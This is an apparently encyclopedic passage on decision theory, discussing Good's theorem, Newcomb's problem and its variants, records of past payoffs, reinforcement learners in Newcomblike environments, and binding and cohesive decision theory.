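Their first case is a clock with a single hand and no markings. The hand points in one of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. The agent can't judge its position exactly from a glance. If it points at 53, she can reliably tell only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers her two bets, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1. One wins if the number is odd and the other if it is even. Before she looks, each has an expected value of −10 cents, so she should decline both.

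Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. Her evidence leaves open two even numbers and one odd number, so her credence in "even" rises to 2/3. The bet on "even" now seems to be worth about 7 cents, so she buys it and loses. If the hand is at an even number, the same reasoning leads her to buy the losing bet on "odd". She will therefore lose 60 cents wherever the hand is, and she knows this before she looks.

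She could see through the trick if she knew exactly what her evidence was. Only position 53 produces the evidence that the hand is at 52, 53 or 54, so she could infer that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. What she sees is compatible with the hand being at 54, and in that case her evidence would be that it is at 53, 54 or 55. Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an observation exclude one another, and here they overlap.

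Many epistemologists reject this description of the case and hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. Someone might also object that a glance should leave her most confident in the middle position. If she gave 53 a credence of 0.8 and its neighbors 0.1 each, she would bet on "odd" and win. Ahmed and Salow answer that the problem returns if each neighbor gets a credence above 0.25 and the bets are suitably priced. They claim only that their description of perception isn't obviously wrong, which is enough to show that "look first if looking is free" is not a platitude. Causal theorists have to take the clock case seriously, because nothing in it depends on how they rank acts.

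The second case depends on a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described. One of 100 tickets will be drawn, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Gamble 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 but prefer Gamble 4, which guarantees a million, to Gamble 3. Suppose they can find out before choosing whether the ticket is above 11. If it is, the two gambles in each pair pay the same as each other. If it isn't, choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Gambles 3 and 4, so people who choose consistently must, in one of the pairs, become willing to take a gamble they now reject. They would rather not find out when they face that pair.

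Nobody who maximizes expected utility can have these preferences. The two pairs differ only in the last column, and the gambles within each pair pay the same there, so that column cannot affect which gamble has the higher expected utility. The example therefore gives a causal decision theorist no reason to refuse evidence. It matters to people who think the theory should make more room for caution about risk. Their critics reply that someone with Allais's preferences would pay a bookmaker a dollar to keep information from her. Ahmed and Salow describe several answers to this criticism without endorsing them.

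In place of Good's theorem, they defend a weaker principle called *Conditionality*: a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so for free. She can still choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so she only gains options. In the drug example, the patient could ask a pharmacist to read her test result and dispense the drug only if she is a responder. This arrangement is worth 52.5 to her, the same as seeing the result herself, even if she never learns the result. The benefit comes from fitting the act to the state. Observing is the usual way to do this, but it fails with the unmarked clock, where looking makes the agent's bet depend on the hand's position in exactly the wrong way.

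### Experiments that alter what they measure

The blood test reveals something that was already true of the patient. But people often learn by making something happen, as she did when she took her first dose. Pruss (2026), in *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, argues that the theorem does not directly apply to such cases. In his example, someone who will have a chance to bet on a coin thinks it equally likely to be fair or double-headed. One person offers to tell her how the previous toss landed, which is a fact whether or not she accepts. Another offers to toss the coin once more and announce the result, which will exist only if she accepts.

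The difference can matter because an experiment may change the payoffs. In one of Pruss's examples, someone will be able to bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in its tank. She could start the engine and read the gauge, but this would burn some of the petrol. Similarly, suppose the patient in the drug example can find out whether she is a responder only by taking a trial dose, whose only drawback is that it lowers a responder's chance of recovering on the full dose from 0.9 to 0.6. Taking the drug would then be worth only 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × (−15) = 45 to a responder, and the trial dose followed by a choice would be worth 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 30 = 37.5. She does better by choosing at once, which is worth 45. The trial dose is worth having only if a responder's chance of recovery stays above 0.75.

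Pruss shows that we would exclude too much if we tried to exclude these cases by requiring each bet to have the same expected utility whether or not the agent performs the experiment. Suppose a coin has already landed, and the agent can win a dollar by betting correctly on how it landed. If she looks first, a bet on heads is almost sure to win, because she will make that bet only when she sees heads. If she doesn't look, it wins half the time. The bet therefore doesn't meet the requirement, even though looking doesn't affect how the coin landed.

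He instead separates performing an experiment from learning its result. Performing it without learning the result must make no difference to what each bet is worth. Once the result is fixed, learning it must make no difference to this either, and whether she learns it must not affect the result. Under these assumptions, performing the experiment without learning the result is as good as not performing it. By Good's theorem, learning the result is at least as good as not learning it. So performing the experiment and learning the result is at least as good as doing neither.

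Pruss is not satisfied, because the argument needs a middle option that may not exist. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, observation produces the result, so nobody could perform the experiment without observing it. He suspects this is only a technical problem, but he isn't sure.

A causal theorist whose dependency hypotheses specify chances can avoid the middle option. She needs only the chance that each result *would* have under each hypothesis if she performed the experiment, and Skyrms's version of the proof already uses these chances. Suppose the bet wins $1 if the next toss lands heads and loses $4 if tails. Her credence in heads is 0.75, so the bet is worth −$0.25 and she should decline it. If an extra toss lands heads, her credence that the coin is double-headed will rise to 2/3 and the bet will be worth about $0.17, so she will accept it. If the extra toss lands tails,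 the coin must be fair, and she will decline.

- double-headed (credence 0.5): the extra toss lands heads, she bets and wins $1
- fair (credence 0.5): half the time the extra toss lands heads and she makes a bet worth −$1.50, and half the time she declines, for an average of −$0.75

The extra toss is therefore worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$0.75) = $0.125 to her. The calculation doesn't depend on how the extra toss would have landed if nobody had made it. It does depend on the assumptions that tossing the coin doesn't change its bias and that her accepting the offer isn't evidence about which coin it is.

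## What records of past payoffs show

To value an extra toss of the coin, the agent had to forecast how it might land and how she would then bet. She could try to avoid such forecasts by looking up the past payoffs of each act whenever she faces a familiar kind of decision, then repeating the act with the best payoffs. This procedure is often called the *law of effect*.

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent who learns this way comes to follow evidential decision theory. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it is worth stating, because many people are surprised to hear evidential decision theory described as doing what has worked well. The procedure uses only the payoffs of chosen acts, which anyone can record. It therefore avoids the problem, in testing decision theories, that nobody can observe what a rejected act would have earned.

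### Repeating what has paid best

Suppose the agent faces the same problem many times, tries each act repeatedly, and records the utility she gets. The argument then has four steps.

1. Take all the rounds in which she did A. Her average payoff in those rounds is the sum over K of (the share of those rounds in which K was true) × u(A and K).
2. As the rounds accumulate, that share approaches the probability of K given A.
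3. Her average payoff from A therefore approaches the sum over K of P(K | A) × u(A and K).
4. If her credences match these probabilities, that sum is the evidential expected utility of A. The act with the highest average is the one evidential decision theory recommends.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an agent who chooses by average past payoff will find the opaque box full in about 90 of every 100 rounds in which she takes only that box, so her average for that choice approaches 900,000. When she takes both boxes, the opaque box will be full in about 10 of every 100 rounds, and her average approaches 101,000. She therefore takes one box, and she doesn't need to know that there is a predictor.

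The argument depends on the rounds being alike, since old averages would mislead her if the predictor's accuracy had changed. It also depends on her continuing to try both acts. Suppose she takes one box in the first round and happens to find it empty, then takes both in the second. If she always repeated the act with the better average from then on, she would take both boxes forever, because the average for taking both can never fall below 1,000 and the average for taking one would stay at zero.

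The averages also depend on how she chooses when she experiments. If she tossed a coin that the predictor could not foresee, the box would be full equally often whether she took one box or both, and taking both would average 1,000 more in the long run. She would get averages of 900,000 and 101,000 only if the predictor were also right about 90% of her experimental choices.

### How a causal theorist reads the same record

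Suppose the record covers 100 rounds of each choice and the results match the predictor's accuracy exactly.

| | Box full | Box empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 90 rounds at $1,000,000 | 10 rounds at $0 | $900,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 rounds at $1,001,000 | 90 rounds at $1,000 | $101,000 |

A causal theorist accepts all these figures. They show how accurate the predictor is and how often the box was full for each kind of chooser. But within each column, taking both boxes paid $1,000 more. One-boxing has the higher average only because most one-boxers had a full box, much as most people who took the useless remedy had mild cases. The box was full in 100 of the 200 rounds. If she weights both rows by that overall share, taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead, as it did before she had any record.

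Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that comparing the average returns of one-boxers and two-boxers can show a correlation but not causation, because the comparison doesn't control for the prediction. An experiment on the effects of the act would hold the prediction fixed, and everyone who took the extra thousand would come out a thousand ahead.

The record also doesn't show that taking one box causes it to be full. Suppose the agent suspects that a hidden mechanism fills or empties the box in response to her choice and works 90% of the time. The record is exactly as probable on this hypothesis as on the usual one about a predictor, so neither it nor another thousand rounds of payoffs would change her credence in the mechanism. The causal rule favors taking one box if that credence is above 1/800 (or above 1/1,000 if the mechanism never fails). Photographs of the inside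 of the box before and after each choice could help her much more than the record of payoffs.

*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) already includes the predictor's track record in the problem. The agent knows that the predictor has often been right about her choices and, as far as she knows, has never been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people in the same situation. Someone who reads this description and decides to take both boxes has already taken the record into account, so seeing the payoffs gives her no new reason to change her mind.

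A very good record raises the question of how the predictor achieves it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by accurately simulating a participant's thoughts, which no present technology can do. He concludes that causal decision theory gives the correct answer in every scenario when it is described concretely, and he thinks people disagree because they don't think about the problem concretely.

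### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In 1981 Lewis reported that one-boxers liked to ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, turns the taunt into an argument in two ways. One version runs as follows:

- In Newcomb's problem, only one-boxing maximizes expected return.
- An option is rational if and only if it maximizes expected return.
- Therefore, only one-boxing is rational.

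Wells objects that "expected return" here just means evidential expected utility, so the middle line assumes what the causal theorist denies. He thinks the argument is better as an inference to the best explanation:

- In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow evidential decision theory are richer, on average, than agents who follow causal decision theory.
- The best explanation is that evidential decision theory gives rational advice there and causal decision theory gives irrational advice.
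- Therefore, evidential decision theory gives rational advice there and causal decision theory doesn't.

Both sides usually accept the claim about who is richer, and Wells thinks nobody needs to test it because it follows from the description of the problem. Greene points out that Nozick wrote only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. Her confidence implies nothing about what anyone actually gets paid, so the claim about wealth follows only if we also assume that her confidence is well founded.

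Gibbard and Harper replied in 1978 that one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities, and Lewis and Joyce agreed. Wells illustrates the reply with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer put the million in the opaque box if the player appeared to have blue eyes, and left it empty otherwise. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually makes $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually makes $1,000. Blue is richer, but he gives up $1,000 every month by leaving the other box, and Green could not have done any better. Evidential decision theory also recommends that both players take both boxes, since they know their own eye color and their choices are no further evidence about it.

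Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On Wells's view, this property explains the one-boxers' wealth the same way blue eyes explain Blue's.

An evidential theorist can object that eye color has nothing to do with how someone makes decisions, whereas the neural property presumably does. Greene makes a related point by comparing the decision theories people use instead of their acts. If we gave people different theories and let an accurate predictor examine them, those whose theory recommends one-boxing would tend to get the million *because* of their theory. But when someone worries that her desire to smoke is a symptom of a lesion that causes cancer, neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so Greene thinks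 she should smoke.

He also rejects the common reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, and the dispute is about whether taking one box is irrational. But he doesn't think the one-boxers' wealth shows that evidential decision theory is right. If evidential and causal theorists can see into both boxes before choosing, they will all take both boxes and tend to be poor. Someone who takes one box even then could ask them the same taunting question.

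Causal theorists can accept much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may agree that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, because the predictor would then fill that box. They can still hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The forecast that supports the preparation is about the effects of *having* the disposition, which a person already standing in front of the boxes can no longer bring about.

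### A fair game in which evidential theorists lose

Lewis looked for a case in which causal theorists could return the taunt "Why ain'cha rich?" and concluded that there wasn't one. The evidential theorist's willingness to pay up to $799,000 to avoid a look into the opaque box isn't such a case. Even after paying, she is usually richer than the causal theorist, because the predictor usually filled her box.

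Wells therefore designed a game, Newcomb Coin Toss, in which everybody has the same chance of a good box. The box contains a check for $6,000 if a fair coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000.

| | Check | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Buy it | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |

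Buying the box seems to lose the agent $3,000 for no benefit. But there is also a light, which a reliable predictor set after the coin toss and after forecasting whether the agent would buy the box. If the box held the check and the predictor expected her to take it for free, the predictor turned the light on. If the box held the invoice and the predictor expected her to buy it, the predictor turned the light off. In the other two cases, the predictor tossed another fair coin to decide whether the light would be on. The agent can look at the light for free before she chooses, but she must pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

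Eva follows evidential decision theory. Suppose for simplicity that she thinks the predictor never makes a mistake, and that she sees the light on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the check. If she takes the box for free, the check is only twice as likely as the invoice.

- buy: $3,000
- take for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = about $2,667

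If the light is off, a box taken for free certainly holds the invoice, while a bought box has a one-third chance of holding the check.

- buy: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = about −$3,667
- take for free: −$4,000

So Eva will buy the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this, and before looking she values it at −$2,000. If she pays to avoid the light, she will take the box for free and average $1,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000, so she pays.

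Casey follows causal decision theory. She looks at the light and, whether it is on or off, takes the box for free, because paying $3,000 would not change what is inside. She averages $1,000 a round, which is $2,000 more than Eva.

Wells concludes that this time the difference in wealth does reflect the quality of the advice. The coin gave Eva and Casey the same chance of a check, and Eva lost money because of her own choice.

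The game also shows how a tally of payoffs can go wrong. Consider a long record of people who all looked at the light, half of whom then took the box for free while the other half bought it. With a perfect predictor, their average payoffs would be as follows:

| | Light on | Light off | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Bought it | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |

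Buyers did better than people who took the box for free, both when the light was on and when it was off, but much worse overall. This is possible because the non-buyers saw the light on three-quarters of the time and the buyers only a quarter of the time. A learner who kept separate tallies for the two states of the light would learn to buy the box every time and lose $2,000 a round on average. One who ignored the light would learn to take the box for free. Sorting the remedy record by severity removed a misleading correlation, but sorting this one by the light creates one, because the light depends on both the prediction and the contents of the box.

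The example works only if the predictor is very accurate. Wells checks the figures for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and Eva still pays. With these payoffs, she would stop paying if the accuracy fell below about 97%. At 90%, she would take the box for free whatever the light showed and would do as well as Casey.

An evidential theorist might reply that Eva loses only because she can't bind herself in advance. If she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free, her theory would recommend it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne have argued that such losses merely show how useful it is to be able to commit. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse than Casey.

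By the same standard, causal theorists can dismiss the case of Professor Finkelstein's coins, where people who refused to look averaged 0 and those who looked averaged 0.7. Finkelstein had turned the coin heads up for the people he expected to look, so the two groups had unequal opportunities.

### When the predictor copies the last choice

Eva and Casey play every month, but Wells stipulates that each always thinks she is making a one-off decision and remembers no earlier rounds. So neither considers how her choice might affect the boxes in later rounds.

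Suppose instead that an agent knows she will play Newcomb's problem ten times, and that the predictor simply copies her. It fills the opaque box if she took one box in the previous round and leaves it empty if she took both. The box is full in the first round. Three of her possible plans would earn the following totals:

- take both boxes every time: $1,001,000 + 9 × $1,000 = $1,010,000
- take one box every time: 10 × $1,000,000 = $10,000,000
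- take one box nine times, then both: 9 × $1,000,000 + $1,001,000 = $10,001,000

A causal theorist follows the last plan. Taking one box costs her $1,000 now and causes the next box to contain $1,000,000, which she will get whatever she does in the next round. In the final round there is no next box to fill, so she takes both. Knowing this in advance gives her no reason to take both in round nine, because the predictor responds only to what she has just done, not to her plans. If she doesn't know how long the game will last, she should take one box whenever she thinks the chance of another round is above one in a thousand.

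Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, reaches a similar conclusion from game theory. He argues that one should take both boxes if the problem occurs once and only one if it repeats indefinitely. Nozick's description doesn't specify which he meant, and Schmidt-Petri thinks this helps explain why both answers seem right to people. But repetition alone doesn't change the causal theorist's answer. If an independent brain scan determined the contents in every round, she should take both boxes every time. Her answer depends on whether her choice comes before the predictor's move and influences it. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes an agent who doesn't know whether the predictor has already moved or will wait to see what she chooses. If it waits, her choice determines what is in the box.

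In the copying game, taking one box fills the next round's box, but she could miss this if she only compared the average payoff of each choice. Suppose she chose by tossing a coin in every round of a very long game. The box would be full about half the time whichever choice she made in that round, so one-boxing would average about $500,000 and taking both about $501,000. To see the effect, she would have to match each choice with the *next* round's box. If she instead took one box for 100 rounds and then both for 100 rounds, one-boxing would average $1,000,000 and taking both $11,000. The predictor is the same in both records, but a learner who repeated the choice with the better average would take both boxes after the first and one box after the second.

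### Reinforcement learners

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies computer programs that learn from payoffs in problems of this kind. Each program keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act and becomes more likely to choose the acts with the highest estimates. A program's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards depend on the situation and the act, but in these environments they can also depend directly on the policy.

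One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose it decided at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers couldn't tell which. Its results would probably show that careful driving was worth the extra time. But if other drivers knew that such cars were always careful, they might cut in front of the cars more often, which would reduce the benefits of careful driving.

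In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. The predictor knows the program's policy but not which act the program will draw from it. If the policy is to take one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The expected rewards are

- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 5(1 − p) + 15p = 5 + 10p
- the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

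The best policy is to take one box every time, which earns 10 each time. But at every value of p, taking both earns 5 more than taking one, so the program's estimates push it towards taking both. If it settles on any policy, it will settle on taking both boxes every time, which earns 5 each time.

Bell and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the program's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable one, meaning a policy that uses no act inferior to another under that same policy. Here the policy plays the part of the agent's decision. The proof assumes that the program eventually almost always chooses acts with nearly the highest estimates, and that if its policy settles, its estimates come to match the true reward of each act under that policy. The program therefore can't settle on a policy that uses an inferior act, because its estimates would come to rank that act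 below another and it would almost always choose something else. For several standard learning methods, the second assumption requires that the program never completely stop experimenting and that rewards change smoothly with the policy.

If the program experiments too little, it could settle on taking one box, because it might never find out what taking both would earn.

A ratifiable policy always exists when rewards change smoothly, but the program may not reach it. In the problem where Death predicts whether the traveler will go to Aleppo or Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that nearly always picks the act with the highest estimate can't follow that policy, so it never settles. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the only ratifiable policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which is also the best policy. In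 simulations, programs that chose more randomly at first and became less random slowly enough reliably learned this policy.

Oesterheld also co-wrote this paper, and its result is consistent with his earlier one. In his earlier argument, the predictor foresees the act itself, so how often an act goes with a full box depends on the predictor's accuracy. In the 2021 version, the predictor sees only the probabilities of the acts and can't foresee which one the program will draw. The program's estimates therefore measure the difference the act makes while the policy stays the same. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor instead foresaw the act with a fixed accuracy, the problem would be an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. With the usual payoffs, the estimates would then approach 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both, and the program would take one.

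The theorem does not support taking both boxes. The program's policy influences what is in the box, so a causal theorist who could set the policy before the predictor examined it would set p to 1. The program never compares policies, because it keeps scores only for acts. Bell and colleagues suggested that a program could in principle avoid the problem by learning how its expected reward depends on its whole policy, though they did not know how practical this would be.

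Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a program that does evaluate whole policies. It considers a range of policies and picks the one with the highest expected reward it can guarantee despite the things it can't assign probabilities to. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 when full. If the predictor's accuracy is a, always taking one box earns 10a on average and always taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − a), so taking one box is better when a is above 0.55. The program took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

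This avoids the 2021 theorem without contradicting it. Aryal and colleagues gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they acknowledge that it has nothing to learn in this problem. They also claim that it takes one box for the right reason, unlike an evidential decision theorist. Their Newcomb experiment can't support that claim, because an evidential theorist with the same information would also switch at 0.55.

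*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a different way a learner can get stuck. Its example is a program that plans a limited number of steps ahead and relies on predictions of its own later behavior. If the program confidently predicts that it will keep choosing badly, it may choose badly now, even when its model of the environment is nearly correct. The example involves no outside predictor, and more accurate beliefs about the environment alone would not fix the mistake, because the error is in the program's predictions of its own behavior.

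## Whether experience can change the decision rule

The programs that learned from payoffs revised their estimates after every round, but nothing they observed changed how they turned those estimates into choices. Conditionalization likewise revises only an agent's credences, so an agent cannot replace its decision rule by conditionalizing on what it observes.

A causal theorist and an evidential theorist who had both studied the record of 200 rounds of Newcomb's problem would still make different choices from each other in the next round.

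People sometimes change how they choose. Suppose someone took both boxes last year and takes only one this year. She may have learned that a hidden mechanism fills the box in response to her choice, in which case she still follows the causal rule, but with new credences. She may have deliberately made herself into a person who takes one box, because she expected a predictor to examine her. Or someone may have persuaded her that the evidential rule is correct. Her choice alone doesn't show which of these happened.

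### A contract against taking both boxes

Before the prediction, a causal theorist can still influence what goes into the opaque box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which she may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that obliges her to pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The predictor makes its forecast after she has signed or refused, and then she chooses.

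If she signs, taking both boxes will bring in an extra $1,000 but cost her $2,000, so the causal rule will tell her to take one. The predictor can foresee this, and in the model it always fills the box for someone who has signed. If she refuses, she will take both boxes as usual. With a credence of 0.5 that the box will be full if she refuses, her four plans have these causal expected utilities:

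| | Then take one box | Then take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract | 700,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse it | 500,000 | 501,000 |

*Sequential causal decision theory*, the causal rule extended to a series of choices, therefore recommends signing and then taking one box. The credence of 0.5 makes refusing look better than it probably is. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and she knows she will take both boxes without the contract, her credence in a full box should be about 0.01, which makes refusing worth only about 11,000. She should sign whenever her credence that the box would be full without the contract is below 0.699.

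After the prediction, signing the contract could no longer put money in the box, so even a free contract would only cost a causal theorist the extra $1,000. An evidential theorist refuses the contract both before and after the prediction. She knows she will take one box anyway, which is worth $990,000 to her with this predictor, and sees no reason to pay $300,000 for a promise to do it.

The agent who signs has not changed her decision rule. She takes one box because taking both would now leave her $1,000 worse off, which is an ordinary causal reason. Suppose that instead of a contract she buys a pill, also for $300,000, that will make her take one box whatever the payoffs are. If the pill works and the predictor knows it, buying it is worth the same $700,000. But when she takes one box, she will be giving up $1,000, and her choice will violate the causal rule.

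The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conditional from nonconditional rationality to explain how preparing to take one box can be rational even though taking only one box is not. Taking both boxes is *conditionally* rational, meaning it is rational given the agent's circumstances, even if she is in them because she failed to prepare. A nonconditional assessment also takes her earlier mistakes into account.

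The pill has to be hard to reverse. Once the predictor has filled the box, she would gain $1,000 by taking an antidote and then taking both boxes. A predictor who could foresee that would have left the box empty. She needs a lasting change in what she will do, so resolving to take one box may not be enough.

### One causal extension and two evidential ones

To apply a decision rule to a series of choices, one has to say how the agent should treat acts that she has not yet performed. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways for an evidential theorist to do this and only one for a causal theorist. In their causal version, the value of an act A is

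value of A = sum over O of Cr(O | history, do(A)) × [u(O) + value of continuing after A and O]

Here O is what the agent will observe next, and the history is everything she has done and observed so far. She uses the same formula to calculate the value of continuing, assuming that she will keep choosing by it.

An evidential theorist replaces do(A) with A, but she must also decide whether her *later* acts count as evidence now. Suppose half of people have the parasite that makes people enjoy petting cats, and 80% of those with it would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of the rest. The agent will meet a kitten this evening and knows that she will pet it. She also has an insurance policy that pays $100 at noon if she has the parasite, and this morning someone offers her $60 for the policy.

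If only her next act counts as evidence, her credence that she has the parasite is 0.5 this morning. The policy is worth $50 to her, so she sells it. If her whole plan counts as evidence, the petting she plans for this evening raises her credence to 0.8 this morning. The policy is then worth $80 to her, so she keeps it. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between updating on what one does next and updating on the kind of agent one is.

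A causal theorist values the policy at $50 either way, because an act treated as an intervention is not evidence of infection. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that intervening on the whole plan gives the same forecast of the next observation as intervening on the next act alone.

Their proof covers only the next observation, however. When their formula is applied to later observations, the act under consideration becomes part of the history, and therefore evidence. Suppose the agent chooses today, but nobody opens the boxes until after a further step in which she learns nothing and her act makes no difference. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the formula gives taking one box a value of 990,000 and taking both a value of 11,000. Their causal theorist would then take one box because of a short delay, although the delay gives her no new influence over the money.

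A stricter causal theorist would avoid this by treating today's act as an intervention whenever she makes a forecast, however far ahead. But tomorrow, when the act is in the past, she will rightly treat it as evidence about the box. She therefore now evaluates tomorrow's choices using different credences from the ones she will use to make them.

### Recommending against the rule's later use

Maher identified this mismatch as the reason causal decision theory can recommend against its own later use. It arises when an earlier act is symptomatic and the evidence it provides might influence a later choice. He argued that the theory can recommend refusing a free look, and can even favor taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the agent knows she will keep using the theory afterwards.

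A bet added to Newcomb's problem shows how this could happen. The predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. After she chooses, but before anyone opens the opaque box, she must bet $10,000 at even odds on whether it is full. If she takes only the opaque box, her credence that it is full will be 0.9 and she will bet on "full". If she takes both boxes, that credence will be 0.1 and she will bet on "empty".

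Suppose she currently thinks she will probably take one box, and her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.8. Betting on "full" is worth 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.2 × 10,000 = 6,000 by her present credences, and betting on "empty" is worth −6,000.

- take one box, then bet on "full": 800,000 + 6,000 = 806,000
- take both boxes, then bet on "empty": 801,000 − 6,000 = 795,000
- take both boxes, then bet on "full": 801,000 + 6,000 = 807,000

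The last plan is best, but she knows she would not carry it out, because after taking both boxes she would follow the causal rule and bet on "empty". Of the plans she would carry out, taking one box is better, so the causal rule recommends it. If her credence that the box is full were below 0.525, she would take both.

She has a causal reason to take one box here because doing so leads her to place the bet she now considers better. She is not trying to get good news about the million, and nobody has persuaded her that the evidential rule is right.

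If she could control the later bet, she would take both boxes and commit herself to betting on "full". This would remove the reason for taking one box, just as Maher showed that control removes any objection to a free observation. But she would be using that control to override the causal rule's later recommendation. The rule's present and later recommendations would still conflict, although by her present judgment the conflict would not leave her worse off.

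Some conflicts between a rule and its later use don't come from a flaw in the rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses Skyrms's idea that a rule is *self-recommending* if an agent who follows it would choose to adopt it for a series of decisions. No sensible rule would recommend itself to someone who expects to forget relevant evidence, since she will later choose with worse credences, or to someone who now values happiness but expects to value only money. Meacham therefore considers only agents who conditionalize, keep their utilities fixed and expect to follow the rule. He argues that even for these agents, neither causal nor evidential decision theory always recommends itself.

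### Whether an inability to bind oneself excuses the rule

Meacham's example for causal decision theory comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her.

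Eve believes that her choice about one piece has no bearing on her choices about the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, declining this one won't prevent her expulsion. If she is going to accept only finitely many, one more won't get her expelled. So she should accept each piece, although she can foresee before the first offer that she will end up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had declined them all.

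Eve could avoid this if she could irrevocably bind herself to accept, say, the first 100 pieces and no more. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that her loss shows how useful binding is and doesn't discredit the rule she followed. They write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They also reject the suggestion that Eve's choices are irrational as a series even though each is rational. A person makes one decision at a time, and they think a standard that applied only to the whole series could not motivate her at any point in it.

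Binding oneself in this sense requires an extra option, and willpower is no substitute. Meacham points out that someone who always follows causal decision theory cannot stick to a plan that violates it, however strong her will, because she would then no longer be following the theory. Unlike the contract in Newcomb's problem, a resolution to take one box with no penalty attached gives the agent no new option.

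The defense relies on the principle that a theory's counterintuitive result doesn't count against it if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham calls this the *Binding Principle* and rejects it because a situation in which Eve can bind herself is a different decision problem, with different options. Although the rule would serve her well in that problem, its bad results when she cannot bind herself still count against it. Omniscience would also be useful to Eve, but nobody thinks we can ignore a theory's bad results for people who aren't omniscient.

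He accepts a weaker principle, that a rule's failure to avoid a bad result would not be a fault if *no* rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself. But some rules do avoid it. He constructs one, *cohesive decision theory*, which uses the agent's initial credences and utilities to rank complete plans covering every decision she might face. It then requires her to do whatever the best plan prescribes for her present situation. An agent who follows it does what she would have bound herself to do, even though she cannot bind herself, so Eve may stop after 100 pieces.

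This answers the claim that Eve's loss was unavoidable, but a causal theorist can still ask why Eve should decline piece 101, since accepting it would get her a little more apple without causing her to accept any other pieces. Cohesive decision theory also has odd results. Its evidential version recommends taking one box even when both are transparent and the agent can see the money. It would also recommend that an alcoholic go to a bar because the best plan is to go and not drink, even though she expects that she would drink. Meacham acknowledges such drawbacks and claims only that Eve's loss counts against standard decision theory, not that cohesive decision theory is best overall.

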